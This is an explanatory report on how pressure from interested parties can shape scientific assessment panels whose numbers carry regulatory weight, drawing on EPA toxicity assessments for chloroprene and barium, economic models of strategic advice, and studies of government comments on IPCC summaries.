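# Pressure on scientific assessment panels when their numbers carry regulatory consequences

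## How a panel's number becomes a binding decision

Governments often have to make decisions that depend on facts only specialists can estimate, such as how much of a chemical people can breathe without harm, how far the climate will warm, or how likely a reactor is to fail. Officials appoint a group of experts, called an assessment panel, to judge the evidence. Some panels produce findings that readers may use or ignore, while others produce a number that goes into a binding decision, meaning a rule, limit, payment or duty that the law enforces. A factory may then have to refit its vents, or an insurer may have to pay for a screening test, because the panel chose one figure rather than another.

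People who gain or lose by a panel's number have a reason to want a different one, and some of them act on it. In this report, "pressure" means trying to change a panel's finding for reasons other than the evidence. Does pressure rise with the legal weight of the number, and does it change the number? These are old questions for chemicals and reactors, and they would arise again if a government justified a rule with a published probability of catastrophe from artificial intelligence. Chemicals are the easiest case to follow because the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes nearly every step from laboratory research to the rules for factories.

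### From an animal study to a limit

EPA's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) produces toxicity values, which are figures for how harmful a chemical is at a given exposure. Agency scientists draft an assessment, which goes for comment to other EPA offices, then to other federal agencies, then to the public and a panel of outside reviewers. EPA offices and other federal agencies review the revised version again before publication. EPA put the assessors, who do not write the rules, in its research office to keep their work independent of the offices that set national standards, according to EPA's *Basic Information about the Integrated Risk Information System*.

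For example, EPA's *Chloroprene* (2010) assesses the chemical used to make the synthetic rubber neoprene. It starts from a two-year experiment that the National Toxicology Program, a federal testing programme, published in 1998. Groups of 50 male and 50 female rats, and the same numbers of mice, breathed air containing 0, 12.8, 32 or 80 parts per million of chloroprene. Even the lowest exposure damaged several organs. The most sensitive were the lining of the nose in male rats, the lungs in female rats and the spleen in female mice.

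The assessors fitted curves to these results to estimate the concentration at which an extra 5 percent of animals would show nasal damage, or an extra 10 percent would show lung or spleen damage. To be cautious, they took the lower end of each statistical range, and they adjusted for continuous exposure. The result for all three effects was about 2 milligrams per cubic metre of air. This figure is the point of departure, the dose in a study from which assessors calculate a safe level.

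They then divided it by uncertainty factors, which allow for gaps in knowledge. Chloroprene got a factor of 3 for the step from animals to people, 10 for differences between people, and 3 because nobody had done a full two-generation study of reproduction. (Each 3 stands for the square root of 10, so the product is 100, not 90.) Two milligrams divided by 100 is 0.02 milligrams, or 20 micrograms, per cubic metre. This is the reference concentration, the level that people can breathe for a lifetime without appreciable risk of effects other than cancer. EPA attaches an uncertainty of perhaps a factor of ten to any such value. The value also doesn't express a chance of falling ill, and EPA's *Risk Assessment for Other Effects* warns against interpreting the ratio of exposure to reference level as a probability.

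Cancer needs a different number because EPA assumes that, for a chemical that causes cancer by damaging genes, the risk shrinks in proportion to exposure and never quite reaches zero. The assessors therefore estimate a unit risk, the extra lifetime chance of cancer for each unit of concentration in air. For female mice, the cautious estimate of the concentration that would give an extra 10 percent of animals liver tumours was 1,580 micrograms per cubic metre. Dividing 0.1 by 1,580 gives a unit risk of about 0.00006 per microgram per cubic metre. Combining eight kinds of tumour raised it to 0.0003. EPA also assumes that such chemicals do 10 times as much harm before the age of two and 3 times as much from then until sixteen, which raises the unit risk over a 70-year life to 0.0005. An outside panel reviewed the assessment and agreed unanimously that chloroprene is a likely human carcinogen.

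One division turns a unit risk into a concentration that a regulator can use:

concentration at an accepted risk = accepted risk ÷ unit risk

Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials accept an extra lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10,000, and that a chemical's unit risk is 1 in 100,000 for each microgram per cubic metre. The acceptable concentration is then 0.0001 ÷ 0.00001, or 10 micrograms per cubic metre. If the assessors double the unit risk, the acceptable concentration halves to 5, even if nothing about the factory or its neighbours has changed.

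*EPA's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) Assessment of Chloroprene* (Vandenberg, 2016) gives a concentration of 0.2 micrograms per cubic metre for a cancer risk of 100 in a million, which EPA generally treats as the upper limit of acceptable risk, and 0.002 for a risk of 1 in a million. Even 0.2 is a hundredth of the reference concentration, so the cancer figure matters most for chloroprene. Vandenberg, a division director in EPA's research office, added that his memo was not binding.

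The duty came later, when a new EPA rule for chemical plants set an "action level" for chloroprene of 0.3 micrograms per cubic metre at the fence of any neoprene plant (EPA, 2024). If the yearly average is higher, the owner has to find the cause and repair it. The agency's fact sheet gives the aim as reducing the risk from lifetime exposure. Denka Performance Elastomer, a neoprene maker seeking an exemption, complained that EPA had gone as low as the required monitors could detect. On either account, the toxicity value drove the limit down but did not determine the choice of 0.3 over 0.2.

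The duty can also lapse without any change to the unit risk. On 13 July 2026, two days before the first compliance deadlines according to Oil & Gas Watch (2026), President Trump exempted 20 plants from the rule, having exempted about 50 the year before. The new exemptions last two years, according to a letter from Rep. McGarvey's office (2026) opposing them. A company that can get an exemption has less need to dispute the unit risk with toxicologists.

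### How far a finding binds

Scientific assessments range from those that only inform decisions to those that bind them, and chloroprene's unit risk falls somewhere in the middle. Reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) are at the weak end. The IPCC assesses climate research for the world's governments, which approve each line of its summary for policymakers in consultation with the scientists who drafted it, according to an IPCC fact sheet. Nothing in that summary requires a country to cut its emissions, although ministers, negotiators and courts may rely on it.

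A panel's finding has more force when the law requires an agency to consider it. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to consult the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, a standing panel of outside experts, when it reviews national limits for common pollutants such as ozone and fine particles. The head of EPA may choose a different limit from the one the panel recommends, but if the proposal differs from the advice in an important respect, the agency must explain why, and opponents can challenge the explanation in court.

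A panel's recommendation has the most force when the law turns it into a duty. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, most private health insurers in the United States must cover, at no charge to the patient, any service that the Preventive Services Task Force grades A or B. A similar provision applies to vaccines once the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices has recommended them and the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has adopted the recommendation. If the task force lowers a test's grade from B to C, which may reflect a modest revision in the test's estimated benefit, insurers no longer have to pay for it in full.

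### Weighing costs against benefits

Many numbers affect regulation less directly, through cost-benefit analysis, which compares a rule's costs to firms and the public with the money value of the harm it is expected to prevent. Where the harm may never happen, analysts multiply its cost by its probability. For example, a rule might cost $100 million a year and prevent an accident that would cost $10 billion. If the yearly chance of the accident is 1 in 50, the expected benefit is $200 million a year, which justifies the rule, but at 1 in 1,000 the expected benefit is only $10 million. Benefit equals cost at 1 in 100, so the result of the analysis changes if a panel's estimate moves from one side of that probability to the other.

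Real cost-benefit analyses have gaps. EPA estimated that its 2024 chemical plant rule would cost $150 million a year and that the smog it prevented would be worth between $6.5 million and $58 million a year. It also estimated some climate effects. It could not put a full dollar value on the cancers avoided, which were the main reason for the rule, so chloroprene's unit risk affected the rule's limits but hardly affected the dollar totals. Some laws exclude costs from the scientific stage. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, EPA judges whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering costs, as the SBA Office of Advocacy, a federal office that represents small businesses, notes in an alert on formaldehyde.

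### Where pressure can enter

Somebody who wants a different outcome can work on the wording, the method, the membership, or the timing and funding of an assessment.

Wording matters even when a number accompanies it. EPA sorts chemicals into five classes, from "carcinogenic to humans" down to "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans". Denka asked the agency to move chloroprene down one class, from "likely" to "suggestive evidence", according to EPA's reply (EPA, 2018). Governments at an IPCC approval session can likewise seek changes to the wording of every sentence in the summary.

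Changing the method can move the number further, because assessors must choose which animals, organ, curve and factors to use. If the assessors had seen no gap in the chloroprene data and dropped one factor of 3, the reference concentration would have risen about threefold. In the same request, Denka asked EPA to replace the unit risk of 0.0005 with 0.0000032, a value from the consultancy Ramboll Environ. By the formula above, this would raise the concentration at a risk of 1 in 10,000 from 0.2 to about 31 micrograms per cubic metre. EPA eventually refused a request to revise the assessment, according to the press summary in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EPA rejects Denka's request to weaken assessment of chloroprene's risk to humans* (2022).

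An official who appoints a panel can influence its numbers without arguing about any of them. The official can pick members whose views are already known, or dismiss those whose views are unwelcome, and let the new members reach their own conclusions.

Delay and budget cuts are even less visible forms of pressure. The chloroprene experiment dates from 1998, the assessment from 2010 and the rule from 2024. The 26-year gap doesn't prove that anyone stalled, but it does show how a polluter benefits from delay, since before 2010 IRIS had no cancer value for chloroprene that a rule-writer could put into the formula. Anyone who can add a round of review, or cut the budget of the people who answer the comments, can keep a chemical without such a value for longer.

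### Telling pressure from review

Honest criticism comes through the same four routes as pressure, often from the same companies, which makes pressure hard to identify. Barium is one example. In 1998 EPA set a reference dose for barium, the equivalent of a reference concentration for something people swallow, at 0.07 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. It relied on two human studies in which barium had not raised blood pressure. Chemical Products Corporation's *Request for Correction of the IRIS Barium and Compounds substance file* (2002) objected that EPA had picked the wrong health effect, and that the federal animal study pointed to the kidney. The company, which makes barium chemicals in Georgia, had paid two university toxicologists to derive an alternative value and had paid for the expert review of their work. It also told EPA that a higher value would lead to looser waste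 rules and therefore higher sales.

Chemical Products Corporation's *Response to December 11, 2003 EPA letter* (2003) shows that EPA turned the request down. EPA then reopened the question, and outside scientists reviewed a new draft in 2004. The July 2005 revision of EPA's *Barium and Compounds* (1987) uses kidney damage in mice as the critical effect and sets the reference dose at 0.2. The company had been right about the organ, but it may have hoped for a larger increase in the reference dose. The point of departure rose 300-fold, from 0.21 to 63 milligrams, but EPA raised the uncertainty factor from 3 to 300, so the final value only tripled. Farland's letter to the company, *Revised IRIS Assessment for Barium and Compounds*, confirmed that the company's request had started the re-evaluation.

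This was review, even though the motive was money, because of the kind of reason the company gave. The kidney lesions were in a government study that anyone could read, the argument would have been just as good from a disinterested toxicologist, and people outside the company checked it. If the company had asked a political appointee to raise the value because jobs in Georgia depended on it, that would have been pressure, even if 0.07 was the wrong number. Regulators do not always follow the evidence. EPA set its 1998 goal for chloroform in drinking water at zero, although a scientific panel it had convened found a threshold below which the chemical would not cause cancer. Industry groups sued, and an appeals court held that the agency had failed to use the best available evidence, according to Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*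 (2000).

A party that cares only about the outcome can still hire experts to present its wishes as a scientific argument, about mouse metabolism for example, and the panel sees the argument but not the reason for making it. Even if every submission is sincere, a manufacturer looks for the errors that cost it money and has no reason to report a value that is too lenient. Unless someone with comparable resources looks for mistakes in the other direction, a long run of valid corrections can still push the numbers toward leniency.

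## What economic models say about who will press for a different number

A company that disputes a toxicity value has to hire toxicologists, commission studies and often wait for years. It will do this only if a different number is worth more to it than the dispute costs. Economists use that comparison to predict who will dispute which numbers. Their predictions depend largely on how the law turns the number into a decision.

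### Estimates near the deciding value

Suppose an agency may adopt a rule only if the benefit exceeds the cost. The rule would cost firms $500 million, the agency values each death avoided at $10 million, and a panel estimates that the rule would avoid 60 deaths. The benefit is $600 million, so the agency adopts the rule. If the panel had estimated 45 deaths avoided, the benefit would have been $450 million and the agency would have had to drop the rule. Lowering the panel's estimate by 25 percent would therefore save the firms up to $500 million.

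The decision flips at a point that anyone can calculate:

deciding value = cost of the rule ÷ value of each death avoided

Here it is 50 deaths. The firms have $500 million at stake whatever the panel estimates, but the change they need varies a great deal.

| Panel's estimate of deaths avoided | Decision | Change that would bring the estimate to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | Reject the rule | Up 11% |
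| 60 | Adopt the rule | Down 17% |
| 100 | Adopt the rule | Down 50% |
| 500 | Adopt the rule | Down 90% |

A different choice of study or curve can easily move an estimate by 17 percent, and a toxicologist could defend either choice in good faith. Moving it by 90 percent usually means persuading the panel to abandon its main evidence. We would therefore expect firms to spend most on disputing estimates near 50, and supporters of the rule to do the same when the estimate falls just short. How near the estimate must be depends on how widely scientists disagree. Denka proposed a unit risk for chloroprene more than 150 times lower than EPA's, and when disagreement is that wide, an estimate might still be moved to a deciding value far from it.

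The panel is not the only target, either. The firms would also defeat the rule if they persuaded the agency that it would cost more than $600 million, or that a death avoided is worth less than about $8.3 million. (The accident probability of 1 in 100 in the earlier example is a deciding value too, and a cost-benefit analysis that used a probability of AI catastrophe would also have one.)

If the firms instead paid a charge of $10 million for each death in the panel's estimate, cutting the estimate by one death would save them $10 million, whether it started at 60 or 500. Under the yes-or-no rule, cutting it from 60 to 51 saves them nothing, while cutting it from 51 to 49 saves the whole $500 million. A smooth rule like the per-death charge should therefore produce some pressure on every number, in proportion to the money involved. The limit for chloroprene is closer to a smooth rule.

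The steepness of the rule also affects how much officials can learn from the number. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) model an official whose decisions vary in proportion to a figure that the affected people can inflate, as when a bank sets interest rates by credit score. The more the figure counts, the more people inflate it. Some are better at this than others, so the official can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount. In one illustration, an official who ignored the inflation would change the decision by one unit for each unit change in the figure, and an official who kept adjusting to the inflated data would settle at 0.7 units. Committing in advance to an even weaker response, such as 0.6, makes decisions most accurate. A yes-or-no rule is the opposite extreme, because a tiny change at the threshold switches the entire decision.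 Applying the model to such rules is an inference, since Frankel and Kartik cover only proportional rules and people who supply their own data.

Drug approval offers a partial test, because a company generally needs a statistically significant result to sell a new drug. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results across phases*, examined results reported to the registry ClinicalTrials.gov. They found no pile-up just past the 5 percent significance threshold for all trials combined, but they did find a jump there in late-stage trials run by small companies. Late-stage trials also produced more significant results than earlier ones. Companies tend to continue only with drugs that did well early on, which explained nearly all of the excess for large companies but only part of it for small ones. The threshold therefore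 seems to have distorted some results and left most alone, even though the companies ran their own trials without an independent panel.

### Why an interested expert gives vague answers

Someone who cannot change a panel's evidence may still be able to change its members, and the decision-maker may then hear from experts who want a particular outcome. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such an expert can credibly convey.

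Suppose a chemical's harm is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. An expert knows the value, but the official who sets the limit does not. The official wants the limit's strictness to match the harm, while the expert wants it 5 points stricter. Each knows what the other wants. The expert can report any value without penalty, and the official cannot check it.

The official cannot rely on exact reports. If the official believed every figure, an expert who had found 50 would report 55. Once the official learned to subtract 5, the expert would report 60, so no exact figure would have a stable meaning.

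An expert who wants stricter regulation than the official does can still report truthfully if the reports are rough. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 100, "low" means below 40 and "high" means above it, and the official sets strictness at the middle of the reported range, 20 or 70. The expert wants strictness set 5 points above her finding. If she finds 30, she wants 35, so she truthfully says "low" because 20 is 15 points too lenient, while 70 would be 35 points too strict. If she finds exactly 40, she wants 45, which is equally far from 20 and 70, so experts with findings below 40 prefer to say "low" and those with findings above 40 prefer to say "high".

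The same reasoning limits the number of messages. Jain and Roy (2026) explain in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* that each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the gap between the two parties' wishes, or 20 points here. Three ranges fit on the scale, running from 0 to 13, 13 to 47 and 47 to 100. A fourth would not fit, because even if the lowest range had no length, the others would need 20, 40 and 60 points, or 120 in total. A fourth message becomes impossible once the gap reaches about 4 points, and a third at about 8. At 25 points the expert can convey nothing.

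The expert's most exact statements come at the end of the scale that she does not favour. If she leans towards strict limits, she can say quite precisely that a chemical is almost harmless, but her warnings cover a wide range. An expert who leans towards lenient limits can be precise only about serious harm. Even so, with three messages the official's typical error falls from about 29 points to about 13. The expert also loses from the vagueness, so before she knows what she will find, she too would prefer the finest set of messages that can be credible.

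Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the proof of the main theorem but confirmed the theorem. In a laboratory test, *An experimental study of strategic information transmission*, messages became less informative as the players' preferences moved apart, as the model predicts, although the most informative equilibrium did not fully explain the players' behaviour.

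Vague advice protects an official who is free to interpret it, but legal force takes away some of that freedom. If the law copies the expert's figure straight into a limit, an expert who has found 50 can report 55 and get exactly the strictness she wants. When the expert and the official want different levels of strictness, optional advice becomes vague, but a binding number could be precise and still misstate what the expert found.

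The gap between what two parties want may also change with circumstances. In Jain and Roy's main example, a regional manager wants a larger factory than headquarters does, and the difference grows when demand looks strong. A forecast of strong demand therefore makes her reports about local suppliers less believable, even though the forecast contains no information about suppliers. Something similar could happen if a government announced, before a panel reported, that the panel's number would decide an expensive rule.

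### What a panel member stands to gain or lose

Scientists face deterrents to lying that are absent from Crawford and Sobel's model. Colleagues may recheck the data, falsifying results takes work, and many people dislike lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) adds a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. The expert still exaggerates a little, and the decision-maker adjusts for it. A perfectly honest expert would do worse, because the decision-maker would still make that adjustment. As the penalty increases, reports approach the truth. Kartik's example is stock analysts, who tend to inflate their recommendations when their firm has underwritten the stock, though concern for their reputation for accuracy limits this. Published data and outside review should have a similar effect on an assessment panel.

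Concern for her reputation can also make an honest adviser less candid. In a model by Morris (1997), a decision-maker cannot tell whether an adviser is honest or always pushes in the same direction. If an honest adviser reports the conclusion that biased advisers always give, she will look biased, and people will take her later advice less seriously. She may therefore keep that conclusion to herself. On a panel, a toxicologist who concludes that a chemical is safer than its current limit implies might keep quiet because the manufacturer's consultants say the same thing. Morris also applies this reasoning to competence, suggesting that a scientist with a surprising result may wait until a run of conservative findings has earned her some trust. IPCC authors may face a similar choice about when to report surprising results.

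Morris also finds that if the present decision matters enough, there is an equilibrium in which the honest adviser always tells the truth, because a good decision now outweighs a damaged reputation later. If it matters too little, she conveys nothing. This implies that a binding number should make honest scientists more candid, contrary to the worry that high stakes corrupt advice. But the publicity around a binding number may also make an unwelcome answer more damaging to a scientist's reputation. In the published version, *Political correctness* (2001), the adviser conveys no information when she cares enough about her reputation. The theory therefore doesn't settle which effect is stronger.

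Personal incentives need not favour industry. In a review of the psychology of advice, Cain (2015) reports that advisers tend to recommend more caution than they would choose for themselves, unless they have a financial motive to do otherwise. Holding advisers accountable or making them disclose conflicts of interest can lower the quality of their advice. The threat of lawsuits should give panel members a reason to overstate a chemical's danger if only people harmed by it can sue over their advice, and to understate it if only manufacturers can.

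### Concentrated costs and diffuse benefits

How hard a group lobbies can depend on how its stake is divided among its members, as well as on the total. Suppose ten firms share the $500 million cost of the rule equally, so that each would pay $50 million. The $600 million benefit, spread over 300 million people, comes to $2 each. A firm that spent $1 million on toxicologists would come out ahead if it raised the chance of defeating the rule by more than 2 percentage points, even if the other nine firms contributed nothing. A person who stood to gain $2 would have no financial reason to spend a day studying mouse tumours. The 60 people whose lives the rule would save have far more at stake, but no one can tell in advance who they are.

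Records of rulemaking fit this pattern. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, studied EPA's limits on toxic air pollution from more than 100 industries. Before EPA proposed a rule, it had an average of 84 informal contacts with industry and 0.7 with public interest groups. Industry later sent 81 percent of the formal comments and public interest groups sent 4 percent. The changes that EPA made after the comments favoured industry by 4 to 1. Petitions or lawsuits followed 22 percent of the final rules, with industry filing twice as many as public interest groups.

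These counts cover whole rules, not just the toxicity values behind them, and they do not distinguish pressure from review. Companies know their own plants, and some of their objections were presumably correct. Heavier participation also does not always bring control. Walters (2019) traced every petition for a rule that three agencies received from 2000 to 2016 and found that businesses may participate more than others, but found little evidence that they had captured the agencies outright.

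Organisations that can afford specialists narrow the gap in influence. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* found that, in a sample of 182 rulemakings, community groups from heavily polluted areas were among the least likely to get what they asked for. Agencies were more likely to make substantive changes when public interest law organisations raised the same concerns.

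### When pressure runs upward or cancels out

Concentrated interests press for a higher number when they would benefit from it. Makers of a substitute chemical or of pollution-control equipment profit if a panel finds more harm, and an agency that has spent years on a rule would prefer an estimate of 50 deaths to one of 45.

The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds navigation works and recommends projects to Congress, provides an example from outside health. Its economists concluded that longer locks on the Mississippi and Illinois rivers would cost more than they were worth. Government Executive's *Army IG says Corps of Engineers rigged data on huge project* (2000) reported the Army inspector general's finding that senior officials then altered the data to justify the $1 billion project. According to CBS News, the officials knew that the changes were mathematically flawed. The Corps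 removed Donald Sweeney, the economist who reported the changes, from the study. According to the record of a later US Senate hearing, many in the Corps felt an obligation to the navigation industry.

The case fits the prediction about direction better than the one about distance. The study's estimated cost was well above the benefit, so the estimate was far from the value that would change the decision. But the officials who wanted the project controlled the analysis, and a large change was little harder for them to make than a small one. Outsiders who have to persuade an independent panel can be expected to be more selective about which estimates they challenge.

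Opposing pressures may cancel out if both sides have similar amounts at stake, can pay for experts and have access to the same data, because each can then expose the other's errors. But Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that adding interested parties can leave a decision-maker worse off when disclosing evidence is expensive. Two people who start with different beliefs will each expect good evidence to move the other's beliefs towards their own. A party that expects somebody else to produce evidence therefore has less reason to pay for its own.

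### What the models leave out

The expert in Crawford and Sobel's model works alone and knows the truth, whereas panel members are unsure of it and can outvote or embarrass a colleague. A cost of lying is also a crude way to model professional norms. Many scientists would not consider giving a false figure, and a panel of them might resist pressure however large the stakes. Scientists also give ranges because the evidence is thin, so vague wording is not by itself a sign of a conflict of interest. Finally, parties can aim at a deciding value only if they know what it is, and there may not be one under a law that excludes costs from the scientific stage.

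### Predictions that evidence can test

- Under yes-or-no rules, disputes should cluster around estimates that a defensible change of method could carry across the deciding value. Under smooth rules they should follow the money at stake. Frequent disputes over hopeless cases would count against this.
- A number should attract more effort once the law attaches a duty to it, even if the science has not changed.
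- Regulated firms should press for lower estimates of harm. Upward pressure should come from people who would build, sell or administer whatever a high number justifies.
- Numbers should move furthest when only one side can pay for experts. When both sides can, there should be more argument and less net movement.
- A panel that people suspect of leaning one way should be vaguer when its findings point that way, and more exact when they do not.
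- If Morris is right about important decisions, honest panel members should become blunter as the legal consequences grow. If reputation matters more to them, they should become more guarded.

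## What changes between the scientists' draft and the approved IPCC summary

Governments work hard on an IPCC summary for policymakers even though it binds nobody, and the economic models would predict less effort over it than over a toxicity value that fixes a factory's limit. Bayer and Crippa (2025), in *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*, counted 4,954 written comments from 42 governments and the European Union on the 43-page draft summary of the IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions. The scientists revise the draft in response to such comments before governments meet to approve it. Researchers can compare the comments with the drafts to see what each government asked for and whether it got it.

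### How the text grows

Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, measured how summaries changed between the scientists' draft and the approved version. Government review and approval usually lengthened them, by 17 to 53 percent across recent assessment reports. The text shrank where a subject was highly sensitive and governments failed to agree. The need for consensus probably explains both results. A delegation can often add a caveat or an example without removing anyone else's text, but when no wording satisfies everybody, the remaining option is to cut the passage.

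Researchers followed the revisions to one summary through every stage. Most came before the approval meeting, while the scientists were answering written comments, and mainly improved clarity, rigour and explanation. Changes made in the meeting leaned more towards policy relevance, fuller sets of examples and nuances of expert judgement. The number of revisions doesn't measure their importance, though, because one change to how confident the experts sound could matter more to a reader than 20 clearer sentences.

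How revisions are sorted also depends on who sorts them, since someone who has run the IPCC process may see a clarification where an outsider would see a concession. Chris Field, one of the study's four authors, had co-chaired an IPCC working group, according to Carnegie Science, where the team worked.

*Defogging Climate Change Communication*, which draws on the experience of a lead author of an IPCC health chapter, attributes the summaries' low readability to repeated exchanges with governments, because scientists may avoid clear statements to head off criticism. Mach and colleagues applied several standard readability measures and found the summaries about as easy to read as other professionally edited assessment summaries. Some became easier to read during government review and others did not. But these measures don't show whether a sentence became simpler because it claims less. *Governmental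 Approval*, a book chapter on the IPCC, raises a similar possibility, that governments may sometimes make the reports less relevant to policy, although approval is meant to make them more relevant.

### Which governments comment, and on what

Bayer and Crippa examined whether governments comment most where they have most to lose. They divided the 2022 draft into 40 passages and matched 4,347 of the comments to them. They excluded comments from the European Union, comments on the whole document, and comments they could not match to a passage. Each government made about four comments per passage on average, but the number varied widely, and in about 40 percent of cases a government made no comment on a given passage.

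Governments of countries with more oil wealth per person commented more. Bayer and Crippa estimate that a country with almost no oil wealth, such as Spain, would send about 3 comments on a typical passage, Denmark about 5, Norway about 9 and Saudi Arabia about 13. A rise in oil wealth from roughly $1,100 to $5,800 per person, one standard deviation above the average on their scale, was associated with 1.2 more comments per passage. The association held when they controlled for national income, emissions, scientific output, delegation size and whether English is an official language.

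Other interests affected which passages governments commented on more than how often they commented. Bayer and Crippa looked at passages on carbon capture and storage (trapping carbon dioxide and keeping it underground) and on farming, forests and other land use. They estimated how much more likely a government was to comment on a relevant passage if its country scored one standard deviation above average on a measure of national interest. The last row instead gives the estimate for small island states.

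| National interest | Passages on | Rise in the chance of commenting |
|---|---|---|
| Large industrial output | Carbon capture | About 40 percentage points |
| Large farm and forest output | Land use | About 40 points |
| High beef consumption | Land use | About 15 points |
| Small island state | Carbon capture | About 15 points, not statistically significant |

One sentence in the draft, for example, described how industry could cut its emissions and ended with the use of carbon capture "for remaining CO2". Norway, an oil producer, asked to delete those three words, which would have removed the suggestion that capture is for emissions left over after other measures. Saint Lucia, a small island state, asked for a footnote on the drawbacks of carbon capture.

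Neither request shows bad faith. Bayer and Crippa say that governments' efforts are not necessarily ill-intentioned, since a global assessment can miss local conditions that a government knows well. A country with a large cattle industry may know more about cattle emissions and also have more to lose from a sentence about them. The study shows that governments read most closely where their interests lie, as anyone would, whether to correct the text or to distort it. It covers only the 42 of the IPCC's 195 member governments that commented, so it can't explain why the rest didn't.

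Hai (2025), in *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, used reports of the approval meetings to record which governments challenged and which defended 574 statements in six summaries. The main division was between older industrial powers, such as the United States, and newer ones, such as India, rather than between large emitters and vulnerable countries. Countries' voting positions at the United Nations accounted for 48 percent of the variation in the sides they took, and their total emissions for 13 percent. Large emitters were more likely to agree with one another where the science was uncertain, which Hai attributes to a shared interest in weak claims. Where the science was firm, they argued about who should bear the cost. Hai treats the evidence on uncertainty as suggestive, but if it holds, firmer science would shift the dispute towards who should bear the cost rather than end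 it.

### How many comments succeed

Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, went back to the same comments to see which ones changed the text. They excluded 598 comments that concerned several passages, 253 that made several points, 304 from the European Union and 153 that only corrected grammar or punctuation, which left 3,646.

Two research assistants compared the draft with a version that showed the authors' changes. They counted a comment as incorporated if the authors had altered the text to address it, in language or in spirit, and separately noted whether the authors had deleted anything. The assistants agreed on incorporation for 86 percent of the comments and on deletion for 94 percent, and Crippa and Bayer resolved the disagreements by hand. The authors incorporated 31 percent of the comments, and 8 percent of the comments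 led to deletions.

Three of the ten comments that Crippa and Bayer drew at random succeeded. India got the word "potential" deleted, Britain got a vague phrase about expanding climate policies changed, and the United States got a clearer caption on a chart. The failures included Norway's request on carbon capture, Argentina's proposal to replace "plant-based diets" with "low carbon options", and Saudi Arabia's complaint that a sentence on projected warming was "policy prescriptive". That complaint was serious because the IPCC is supposed to inform policy without recommending it.

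The United States sent the most comments in this set, 540, followed by France with 393, Britain with 381, Germany with 241 and Saudi Arabia with 202. Saudi Arabia averaged about 5 comments per passage, while the earlier estimate for oil wealth implied 13. The later count omits some comments that the earlier one included, but probably not enough to explain the difference, so the earlier estimate seems too high for the richest oil producers.

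A 31 percent success rate is hard to interpret alone. The coding counts a changed number and a changed adjective equally, and if three governments request the same edit, it can count three times. Nobody has compared the rate with that of expert reviewers who have no government behind them, which would show whether authors give governments special treatment. The rate also covers only the written stage, and a government whose comment fails can raise the point again at the approval meeting.

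Neither paper appears to have been published in a journal yet. The Climate Social Science Network lists the 2025 paper as a working paper, although it describes a companion study of approval meetings as forthcoming in the journal *PLOS ONE*. The 2026 paper is a working paper for a special issue on individuals in international relations. The studies by Mach's team and by Hai have both appeared in journals.

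### Authors and governments from the same country

Crippa and Bayer's main claim is that authors are kinder to comments from their own governments. Testing this requires knowing who dealt with each comment, which the IPCC does not publish, so they worked it out in steps:

- Each comment gives a page and line, which identifies a passage of the summary.
- Each passage ends with references to the chapters of the full report that support it.
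- Each chapter has a list of authors, with the institutions that employ them.

They then calculated what share of those authors worked in the commenting country. They classified authors by employer rather than citizenship because they suspected that careers were the motive.

The American comment on the chart is an example of the method. The draft showed solar and wind power with about the same capacity in 2020 but wind with twice the share of electricity, and the United States asked for an explanation. The chart's caption cited chapters 2 and 6, which together had 24 authors. Three of them (12.5 percent) worked at American universities. Including a fourth, who worked at an American research laboratory, raises the share to 16.7 percent.

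Rich countries with many scientists send more authors and probably also write better comments, so Crippa and Bayer controlled for each country's general success rate and for how easily each passage changed. Their estimate relies on differences within a country, such as Britain supplying more of the authors for one passage than for another. Each extra percentage point of academic authors from the commenting country raised a comment's chance of being incorporated by 0.7 percentage points. On a passage about energy demand, where British academics made up 12 percent of the authors, this raised a British comment's chance by about 9 points.

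The predicted chance was 63 percent at the top of the range, where about a third of the authors were academics from the commenting country, and 43 percent where none were. Both figures are model predictions, not raw rates, so they can exceed the 31 percent average. The chance of a deletion rose from 4 to 8 percent, but that estimate was only weakly significant.

Shares of a third are rare, however, and the overall effect on the summary is much smaller. In the simplest analysis, which does not adjust for country or passage, a comment had a 28.6 percent chance of success if none of the academics on the passage came from the commenting country, compared with an average of 31 percent for all comments. Even if favouritism explained the entire difference, it would account for about 90 of the roughly 1,130 comments that the authors incorporated.

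### Career incentives, expertise or pressure

Crippa and Bayer doubt that governments pressure authors directly. Direct pressure should work best on authors employed by governments, but the clearest effect was among university academics, and it was not statistically significant among authors who worked outside universities and research institutes. Crippa and Bayer infer that academics have something to gain. A government can appoint a helpful scientist to a commission or nominate her for an international post. It can also direct research money towards subjects that IPCC reports stress, which benefits authors who work on them. Those authors don't need to be pressured, because they already want the same wording as their government.

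The evidence against direct pressure is weaker than it looks. Only about 5 percent of the report's authors worked for national ministries, and the analysis pools them with people from companies and other international organisations. The estimate for that mixed group was 0.5 points per percentage point of authors, the same as for university and institute researchers combined, though less precise. The estimate for deletions was zero, but for incorporation the data can't show that ministry staff behaved differently from researchers.

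Appointments are also a doubtful motive at the IPCC because, as Crippa and Bayer note, governments do not learn which author accepted a comment. That leaves research money and reputation, which might explain the pattern, but so might expertise. A country with many good researchers on energy demand will supply more authors for that chapter, and its officials can consult the same researchers when they write comments, so those comments should be better than the country's comments on other subjects. Allowing for a country's average success rate doesn't remove this difference, and neither do Crippa and Bayer's checks on the length, readability and vocabulary of comments. Expertise would also explain why academics show the clearest effect, since the number of academics a country has on the panel is a better guide to its research strength than the number of its civil servants or oil company staff.

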